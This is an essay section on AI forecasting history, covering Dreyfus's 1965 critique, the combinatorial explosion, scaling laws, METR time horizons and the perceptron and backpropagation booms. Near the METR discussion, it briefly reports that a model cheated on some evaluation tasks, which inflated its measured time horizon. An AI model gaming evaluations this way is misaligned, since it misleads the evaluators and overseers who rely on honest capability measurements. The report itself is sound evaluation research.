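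Symbolic AI also brought in almost no revenue from use. IBM had supported the field early on and employed Samuel, but an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. The one remaining test is expert expectation, and Simon's and Good's predictions would have been enough to pass it.

### Dreyfus's report

The best argument against a restart came out in December 1965, in a critique Hubert Dreyfus wrote for RAND, the Air Force think tank where Newell and Simon had developed the Logic Theorist. He reviewed four fields and found that three had dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

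In game playing, Dreyfus pointed to chess. A program at Los Alamos had played a weak but legal game on a six-by-six board in 1956, and Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a more elaborate program two years later. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves. He saw hardly any improvement in nine years beyond the move to a full-sized board.

In problem solving, he noted, Newell had conceded in 1962 that most of the difficulties in organising programs like GPS remained unsolved to some extent. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by then.

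Machine translation had gone worst. Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years trying to get from there to good translations. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, said the early optimism was an illusion because the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the easiest ones.

Pattern recognition had no easy early success that led to later disappointment. Several programs could learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but most relied on a person to choose the features that distinguish one letter from another.

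Dreyfus then argued that the trouble kept coming back because the programs lacked three abilities that people use. People take in a whole situation at the edge of awareness, as when a chess player notices an undefended rook before working out any moves. They tell what is essential to a problem from what is incidental. And they tolerate ambiguity, settling the meaning of words only as far as the situation requires.

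Dreyfus's example of the second ability is the most damaging to the claim of generality because it comes from GPS itself. One version of the program first solved a simplified form of a logic problem and used the result as a plan for the full one. To make this possible, Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the program's twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus observed that this sorting was the insight the program was supposed to explain, and that people had done it before the program ran.

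Dreyfus illustrated the problem of ambiguity with an example from Bar-Hillel. A child looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translation program would need that fact and an unlimited number of others like it, as well as a way to find the relevant one. Dreyfus concluded that success in logic or checkers, where every relevant fact is explicit, gave no reason to expect success where the facts are open-ended. He compared the field's progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

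### How much of it was right

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, attacked the report at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He thought Dreyfus was technically incompetent, and several of his criticisms had merit. Dreyfus wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep, but Papert calculated that with only five choices at each move, a game would take centuries. Dreyfus also assumed that a computer has to go through a long list item by item, although programmers already had much faster ways to look things up.

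Papert's favourite example was chess. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the situation in 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of his sentence, but he had also used the lack of progress in chess as evidence that symbolic AI was near its limits, and those limits were further away than he thought.

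The charge of stagnation was also weak because, as Papert complained, Dreyfus relied mostly on early papers collected in a 1963 anthology. His bibliography includes neither STUDENT nor ANALOGY, and he discussed integration programs in a footnote, saying their success was unclear until someone tested them against human professionals. Nine years is also a short time in which to tell a permanent obstacle from a temporary slowdown.

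More importantly, Dreyfus was right that the programmers were supplying much of the intelligence, and that performance on formal problems was a poor guide to performance on language and everyday situations. Readers could check his reasons in the researchers' own papers. Papert's reply does little to answer these points. He showed that Dreyfus misunderstood how some programs worked and that particular programs had improved, but the improvement in chess was on a formal problem.

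The report's claim about digital computers now looks wrong if taken literally. Dreyfus wrote that significant developments in the harder areas must await a different sort of machine, for which the brain was the only prototype. But neural networks run on digital computers, and Wollowski (2024) judged in his lecture slides on the report, *Alchemy and AI*, that they outperformed people in all four of its fields except problem solving, where they have since advanced a great deal. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus as referring only to digital computers programmed symbolically, and that narrower claim is much easier to defend. Dreyfus even quoted with approval Shannon's idea of a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

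Dreyfus's argument is a good reason for forecasters not to start a new clock in 1956, but it would also support starting one later if a method without the limits of symbolic programs appeared.

### The view from 1970

Five years later the field had more to show. By 1969 GPS had worked on eleven kinds of task, all puzzles or formal exercises. Greenblatt's program played respectable tournament chess. At Stanford, the Dendral project was inferring molecular structures from mass spectrometer data. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, calls Dendral AI's first significant success on a problem in a difficult scientific field. The AI group that computer scientists had founded within their professional association in 1966 already had around 600 members.

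The most impressive program, SHRDLU, was only just appearing. Terry Winograd described it in an MIT thesis of early 1971. It held typed conversations about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. If a user told it to put a block taller than the one it was holding into the box, SHRDLU would work out which block the user meant, clear anything off the top and move it. It could also answer questions about what was on the table, ask which of two pyramids the user meant, and explain an action by naming its goal. Someone who had seen only STUDENT would have found this a striking advance in six years.

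There were also setbacks in 1966. Samuel's checkers program lost all eight games it played against two of the world's best players, and machine translation lost its US government funding. Nobody had yet measured the returns to more computing or more staff.

Papert also admitted in his essay that AI might need far larger inputs than it had. His best argument against Dreyfus was that nobody should draw conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade", because machines a thousand or a million times larger might do what those could not. He thought intelligence depended on a great deal of knowledge and so would need a large system, and he mentioned ideas that might take a hundred man-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits. The IBM 7094, a leading scientific computer of the early 1960s, had a main memory of little more than a million bits.

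This defends the field but undermines the case for a restart. If the machines were too small for failure to mean much, they were probably also too small to succeed. The reasoning of one of AI's strongest supporters therefore implies that the period in which AGI was possible had not yet begun.

### Small artificial worlds

Winograd's SHRDLU impressed people because it seemed to understand English. It came close within its world, but largely because that world was so limited. The program had a complete record of the size, colour and position of every object on the table, and the table could contain only what Winograd had put there. The ambiguity of a word like "pen" could not arise, because the table had neither writing pens nor animal pens.

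Minsky and Papert called such settings micro-worlds, and in 1970 they planned to devote much of their laboratory's effort to them. But this simplification removed the difficulty itself, since deciding which of countless facts bear on a situation is a large part of what people do when they understand one. By contrast, physicists can study balls rolling down frictionless slopes and add friction afterwards because friction is a correction to a law that already holds. Dreyfus illustrated the problem of deciding what is relevant with horse racing. A program can compare horses by age, jockey and past results, but a race may depend on an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner, and no one can list all such possibilities beforehand.

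The other programs were protected in similar ways. Evans gave ANALOGY its figures as coded lines and curves, so it never had to process an image of the page. Papert reported that MIT's robot arm could catch a ball, and explained that this worked because a ball is visually simple. STUDENT treated the word "times" as an instruction to multiply. Bobrow recognised that it would therefore interpret "the number of times I went to the movies" as the product of "the number of" and "I went to the movies".

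Small worlds also made search look easier than it was, because a search that is trivial with a dozen objects can be hopeless with a thousand. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who visited the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the methods "didn't seem to work" on larger problems.

A forecaster in 1970 didn't have Hillis's experience, but could have asked how much of a program a programmer would have to rewrite to move it to a new subject. For SHRDLU, that meant most of the vocabulary and all the information about objects and actions. The answer matters for the first test as well as the second. Seven or eight successes at different tasks look like broad progress if they are independent, but researchers had chosen each task partly because its rules were exact and its facts few.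 Another success of the same kind was therefore weak evidence of progress on tasks without those advantages. A forecaster who simply counted demonstrations could have restarted the clock in 1965 and felt surer of it in 1970, but one who had read Shannon and Dreyfus and asked what the demonstrations had in common had good reason to wait.

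## Why did symbolic programs fail on larger problems, and is deep learning different?

Methods that worked with a dozen blocks on a table failed with a thousand objects mainly because the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Training a neural network involves no such search, and researchers can estimate beforehand how much its error will fall if they spend more. Deep learning therefore seems to pass the third test, predictable returns to inputs, which symbolic AI failed. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because chess programs also improved smoothly with more computing, and a network's error, which researchers can predict best, is not what someone forecasting AGI most wants to know.

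### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program has to find a sequence of steps and has b choices at each one. After one step there are b possible positions. Each leads to b more, so there are b × b after two steps and b^d after d steps. A chess player has about 35 legal moves. If each player's turn counts as a step, looking four steps ahead means examining 35^4, or about 1.5 million, positions, and looking eight steps ahead means about 2 trillion. For a whole game of 80 steps, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives a figure of about 10^123.

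By the same formula, a faster machine helps little. A program that can examine C positions can search log C / log b steps ahead, so a chess computer that is a thousand times faster can search slightly less than two steps further. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) singled out this problem, called the combinatorial explosion, as a general cause of disappointment in AI.

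McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his reply to Lighthill, that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic normally means a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

A heuristic works by making b smaller. If a chess program considers only the five most promising moves at each step, searching eight steps ahead takes about 390,000 positions instead of 2 trillion, and the computation once needed for eight steps now covers seventeen. The number of positions still grows exponentially, so the search still becomes impractical, but at a greater depth. The heuristic may also discard the right move. McCarthy reported that chess programs usually went wrong because they had not examined some line of play, and less often because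 they had misjudged a position they reached.

One form of pruning avoids that risk. If a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, this method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the count from b^d to about b^(d/2). Each extra step in chess then multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35.

Heuristics are also why a forecaster in the 1960s could not have plotted how performance improved with inputs such as computing speed. A good heuristic could improve a program more than a thousandfold increase in speed would, but progress depended on people inventing each one separately.

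Programs also needed more knowledge as problems grew. A program that plans actions has to know what each action leaves unchanged, such as the colour of a block when it is moved. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar describe one natural way of writing this down, in which every pair of an action and a fact needs its own statement. Ten actions and fifty facts need 500 statements, while a thousand actions and ten thousand facts need ten million. That growth is much slower than exponential, but people had to write the statements and, as builders of expert systems later found, keep them up to date.

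### What Cook and Karp added

In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook studied a problem from the elementary logic in which the Logic Theorist had worked. The problem is to decide whether a formula built from statements can be made true by choosing which statements are true and which are false. With n statements there are 2^n combinations to try, about a million for 20 statements and more than 10^30 for 100, but checking any one combination is quick. Cook showed that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into this one. A year later Richard Karp showed that the same is true of 21 well-known problems, including versions of scheduling, packing and map colouring. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

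Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In 1965, a forecaster could reasonably hope that the explosion only meant programmers had not yet found the right trick. After 1972, that hope was less reasonable, because a trick that always worked would have had to solve a large collection of problems that mathematicians and engineers had separately failed to solve.

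These results concern only the worst case, though. Modern programs routinely solve Cook's problem for industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of statements, because formulas from real designs have structure that a program can exploit.

Training neural networks is also hard in theory. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tiny network, with two hidden units and one output, can fit a given set of examples. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of connections, without listing every possible network. The training program calculates whether strengthening each connection slightly would raise or lower the error, adjusts all the connections a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. This can produce a good network, but it doesn't guarantee the best one. Formal hardness therefore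 can't explain why symbolic programs stalled and deep learning did not.

### How scaling laws work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or more exactly to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its error is low if it gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many such models of different sizes and found that the error followed simple power laws, some of them over a range of more than ten million to one. For computation, the law was roughly

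**error = (constant / computation)^0.05**

Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues also used their fits to recommend increasing model size faster than the amount of data, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. Two years after Kaplan's work, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion connections and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many connections and used about the same computation. Hoffmann's team also split the error into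 a term that shrinks as the model grows, a term that shrinks as the data grows, and a floor that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable.

So the first widely used scaling law was a poor guide to spending the money, but people could still plan with it. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final error of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Symbolic AI researchers in the 1960s had no comparable way to predict how their programs would perform at larger scales.

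A forecaster in 2012 could not have pointed to scaling laws either. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* gives a history in which the earliest power law for deep learning dates from 2017. Someone who restarted the clock for deep learning in 2012 would have had no better evidence on this test than someone who restarted it for symbolic AI in 1965. The evidence became strong about eight years into the deep learning boom.

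### Scaling in 2025 and 2026

The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. The supply of text is one limit on pre-training. By Hoffmann's rule, a tenfold increase in computation requires about three times as much data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. This supply is about 200 times the amount of text Chinchilla needed, which by the same rule is enough for roughly 40,000 times its computation. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text or generating more with other models, but a power law fitted to fresh human text may not predict the results.

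Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time finding out whether its returns are predictable. They found that success on held-out mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

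**gain = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M / C)^B)**

Here C is the computation spent, M is the amount of computation that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The actual results followed it closely.

This prediction was made in advance, but it describes a different kind of return. A curve with a ceiling flattens out, and more training of the same model on the same problems then achieves almost nothing. The ceiling depends on the method. Just calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% of the problems. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that looked better with little compute could end up worse with more. Further gains therefore depend partly on researchers finding better methods, which is closer to the old search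 for heuristics than the smooth curves suggest.

Reinforcement learning has also benefited from starting small. By Khatri and colleagues' figures, it used only 3.75% as much computation as pre-training in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI increased the computation it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. A developer starting from 3.75% can multiply the amount by about 27 before reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pre-training. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total computing budget.

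It is less clear how far the gains carry over to other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to the early part of training to predict the later part, and found that the reliability of the predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

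Developers can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, but the extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to tell which answer is right. On a task called BoxNet, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested solved 3.8% of the problems in one attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, it solved 9.9% and 51%. On mathematics itself, they more often found that training raised the success rate for one attempt and lowered the rate for 1,024. Training had made good answers more likely on the first try but, for some problems, had eliminated approaches that occasionally worked.

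### Chess programs had a smooth curve too

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs set versions of his chess machine Belle against one another, differing only in how far they looked ahead, from three steps to nine. Each additional step was worth very roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at the greatest depths. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% against them.

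This is a scaling law in all but name. With good pruning, a step costs about six times the computation and buys about 200 points. Both there and in deep learning, inputs have to multiply for performance to rise steadily:

| Curve | Input multiplied by | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, full search | 35 | One more step ahead |
| Chess, best-case pruning | 6 | One more step ahead, about 200 rating points |
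| Language-model error (Kaplan) | 10 | Error falls by about 11% |
| Repeated attempts at BoxNet (Cheng and colleagues) | 1,024 | Success rises from 3.8% to 34% |

The chess curve could even support a forecast. Belle earned a master's rating of about 2250 in 1983, and the world champion Garry Kasparov was rated around 2800 in the 1990s. Closing that gap of some 550 points would have taken about three more steps of search, and so about 200 times the speed. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 1,250 times as many positions per second as Belle when it beat Kasparov in 1997, so a forecast from the curve would have been off by about one step.

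Expert judgement did worse. McCarthy reasonably wrote in his review that master-level chess would require more than improving existing tree-search methods, and that programs would have to recognise patterns and "chess ideas". But Belle became a master within about ten years, mostly by searching deeper. The combinatorial explosion was real, but programs could play chess better than people with far less than a complete search.

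So symbolic AI did have predictable returns in one domain, although nobody had measured them by 1965 or 1970, when a forecaster would have needed them. The two eras don't differ much in the shape of the curve or, given Thompson's results, in whether returns were predicted in advance. Falling costs helped both, since cheaper chips made both large networks and deeper chess search affordable.

But chess programs were unusual among symbolic programs because what they mainly lacked was computing power. A program meant to understand ordinary English needed more facts and rules, which people had to supply. Unlike hardware, programmers' time does not halve in price every couple of years. Deep learning replaced much of their work with computation and text that people had already written for other reasons, so cheaper hardware could help with language too. This advantage weakens when developers run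 short of existing text or have to pay specialists to write and check new training problems.

The strongest argument from scaling laws for treating deep learning as a new regime is that one curve covers so many subjects. Thompson's curve measured only chess, and another 200 rating points brought no one closer to a program that could translate a sentence. A language model's error is measured across everything people write about, from recipes to proofs, and a single method lowers it. Researchers have also found power laws for image recognition and generation. The newer curves for reinforcement learning are narrower, more like Thompson's, because they measure success on a particular kind of problem that a program can score.

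### Does predictable error mean predictable abilities?

People choose a language model for the tasks it can do, not for its average error in predicting the next token. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models performed no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. A forecaster who looked only at the small models would not have expected the improvement. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. For example, if a model must get every digit right in a ten-digit answer to a sum, a gradual rise in its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 80% to 95% sharply raises its chance of a perfect answer, from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

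This explains the leap, but the difficulty remains because users often need the whole answer. Still, abilities are sometimes predictable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but said that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

The best-known attempt to track abilities directly is the time horizon, a measurement by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time. In its basic form,

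**log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t)**

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are fitted numbers. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This does not mean that it had an even chance on every task of that length. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

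GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Horizons doubled five times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about once every six months. METR (2026) put the doubling time at seven months for models released from 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts made in January 2026 for AI's software engineering ability that year already seemed much too conservative a month later.

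This trend is only loosely tied to the scaling law for text, as a rough calculation shows. If a long task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it, halving the chance of a mistake at each step doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If mistakes fell in line with Kaplan's error, each doubling would take a million times the computation, and nobody increased computation by close to that much between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The chance of a fatal mistake must have fallen for other reasons, such as reinforcement learning, better tools and agents that notice their errors and recover. The law for next-token error would therefore have been nearly useless for forecasting task lengths.

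The time-horizon trend also differs as evidence from Thompson's or Kaplan's because METR plots horizons against release date, and computation, staff and methods all changed over those years. The trend shows that progress was fast and fairly steady while spending grew, but not how much progress a given increase in spending produced or what would happen if spending levelled off.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and accepted that time horizons have grown exponentially, but found that the time people need for a task is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness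 check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those runs are left out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR regards none of these figures as robust. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),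 adds that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The most serious objection comes from data on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at agents' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that agents reach that success rate only on tasks that take people up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

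Eighty per cent is a demanding standard, and the same companies' agents often succeed at much longer jobs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though they fail at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which would lower any measure of reliability. Even so, a gap of thirty or forty times is too large to ignore. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

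Other evidence from inside a company points to faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. If the estimate is right, it is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the speed.

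Returns from deep learning are therefore more predictable than those from symbolic AI were in the 1960s. The evidence is strongest for next-token error and weaker for the length of well-defined tasks. For work that takes judgement, there is almost no trend to extrapolate. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because, unlike in chess, where the rules determine who has won, no program can quickly check whether an answer is good.

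## Were the neural-network booms of 1958 and 1986 false starts, or the right method too early?

Deep learning is the third boom in neural networks. The first began in 1958 with a machine called the perceptron and the second in 1986 with a better training method, and both faded. It is hard to judge whether they should have restarted the clock, because the basic method was right, and today's language models are neural networks too. What researchers lacked was mostly computing power and data, and by 1988 a forecaster could have worked out roughly how much more computing power they needed.

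### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt (1958), a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, told readers of its magazine that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The US Navy, which was paying for the work, held a press conference that July. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), the Navy promised a machine that would be able to walk, talk and reproduce, and would be "conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces a New York Times headline that read "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

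The design was simple. An image fell on a grid of light sensors, and random wires connected the sensors to a layer of association units, which switched on when enough of their sensors were lit. A response unit added up the signals from the association units, each multiplied by an adjustable number called a weight. If the total was above a threshold, the machine output "square", and otherwise "circle".

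In the version that mathematicians later analysed, the weights change only after a mistake. If the machine classifies a square as a circle, the rule adds each unit's signal to its weight, so the units that responded to this square count for more next time. If it classifies a circle as a square, the rule subtracts each unit's signal from its weight.

This works for any task that is linearly separable. With two signals, each example is a point on a sheet of paper, and the task is linearly separable if one straight line can put all the squares on one side and all the circles on the other. With more signals the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that the rule then finds a correct boundary after a limited number of mistakes:

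**mistakes ≤ (R / γ)²**

Here R is the distance from zero to the farthest example, and γ is the gap between a good boundary and the nearest example. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give the proof. Each mistake moves the weights at least γ in the direction of a correct setting, so T mistakes move them at least Tγ. But the rule corrects the weights only when they point the wrong way, which keeps their size to at most R√T. Since Tγ can't exceed R√T, T can't exceed (R/γ)². If R is 10 and γ is 1, the machine makes at most 100 mistakes.

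Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% on new ones. More units would bring both rates closer to 100%. The physical machine, the Mark I, had 400 sensors and 512 adjustable weights. It told squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy, and X from E perfectly after 20 examples, according to *The machine that learned too early*.

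The perceptron was a single method that could learn different tasks without reprogramming, which no symbolic program of the time could do. But its range of results was narrow. Rosenblatt expected perceptrons to recognise human profiles, aircraft and, with slight changes, speech, but he could only show them recognising shapes and letters. He also admitted that the version he had developed so far could not form useful categories without a person supplying the right answers. On its own, it ended up giving the same response to everything.

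### What one layer of weights cannot do

The simplest task that defeats a single layer is exclusive-or: answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂, and let b be a fixed number that sets the threshold, so that the unit answers yes when the total is above zero. The four cases require:

- Both inputs off, answer no: b < 0
- Only the first on, answer yes: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the second on, answer yes: w₂ + b > 0
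- Both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist, and a single unit can get at most three of the four cases right.

A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on only if both inputs are on, and the output unit switches on if the first hidden unit is on and the second is off.

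Minsky and Papert published their critique, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. A perceptron like Rosenblatt's can compute exclusive-or, the example to which people often reduce the book, if one of its association units happens to detect when both inputs are on. The book's stronger results concern what happens as images grow. A perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd only if at least one association unit is wired to every point in the image. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs units wired to a number of points that grows without limit as images get larger.

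Minsky and Papert guessed, but did not prove, that extending perceptrons to several layers of learned weights would be "sterile", and they left the question for research. Their guess was reasonable, because no good method of training such networks was widely known at the time, but it was wrong.

In the usual account, *Perceptrons* (1969) ended the first boom. The DARPA neural-network study (1989) attributes the agency's own decision to drop the field to the book, but dates the researchers' "wilderness years" from 1960, nine years before the book came out. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed participants and found that the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later paper, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the book's results, that researchers had to abandon the approach,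 came from symbolic AI's rise as an institution with its own money and authority. Researchers closer to the subject interpreted the results in more than one way.

That is persuasive about why the argument stopped, but a forecaster can't use it to judge whether more money would have brought deep learning sooner. Olazaran treats technical superiority as established by a controversy's outcome, so he doesn't use it to explain that outcome. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* doubts that neural networks could have worked twenty years earlier, because they would probably have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

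### Backpropagation

When a network has a hidden layer, an error at the output may come from any of the earlier connections, and the perceptron rule doesn't show which ones to change. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation, in the journal Nature. Paul Werbos had described the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed.

The method needs units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the result. Take a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output:

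1. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0, so the hidden unit receives 0 and outputs 0.5, the midpoint of its curve. The second weight is 2, so the network's output is 1. The right answer is 2, so the output is 1 too low.
2. Raising the second weight slightly raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because the hidden unit's output is 0.5. Multiplying by the shortfall of 1 gives a correction of 0.5.
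3. Raising the first weight slightly raises the hidden unit's output by 0.25 times as much, the slope of the curve at its midpoint. The second weight doubles this to 0.5, so the correction is again 0.5.
4. The training program moves each weight by a tenth of its correction, to 0.05 and 2.05. The output rises to about 1.05, and the process repeats.

A large network works the same way. The program starts at the output and works back through the layers, using each layer's results to calculate those for the layer before it, so one pass gives the correction for every weight. Three years later George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. So the limits found in 1969 no longer applied, though the proof didn't include a method for finding the right weights.

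### The second boom

NETtalk, built by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, learned to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. After training on about a thousand words of a child's speech, it got 78% of the sounds right in a further passage. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network on 7,291 handwritten digits from American postcodes and reported in 1989 that it misread 5% of new ones. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that the company NCR built the laboratory's technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996.

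The DARPA study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988, reviewed 77 applications and described others like these:

- A network trained on 104 sonar echoes told a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor with 90% accuracy on 104 new echoes, about as well as human operators.
- A vowel recogniser, trained on half of about 330 recordings of 67 speakers, equalled the best conventional program.
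- A robot learned to insert a forklift into pallets after a person guided it through as few as seven examples.

Only four of the applications were in regular use, all on personal computers. One approved loans, one monitored a light-bulb production line, and one recognised a hundred spoken words. The most successful used a single neuron to stabilise voice signals on long-distance telephone lines.

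These tasks were more varied than the perceptron's, so a forecaster could have given the boom partial credit for breadth. But they were small problems of recognition or control, and the networks mostly just matched existing methods. People also prepared the inputs. The vowel recogniser, for example, received two measured frequencies for each vowel, not the raw sound. The boom did better on generality, since backpropagation trained NETtalk, the sonar network, the vowel recogniser and the digit reader. Several of the other applications used quite different kinds of network, though, and the study predicted that neural networks would find a niche alongside other methods.

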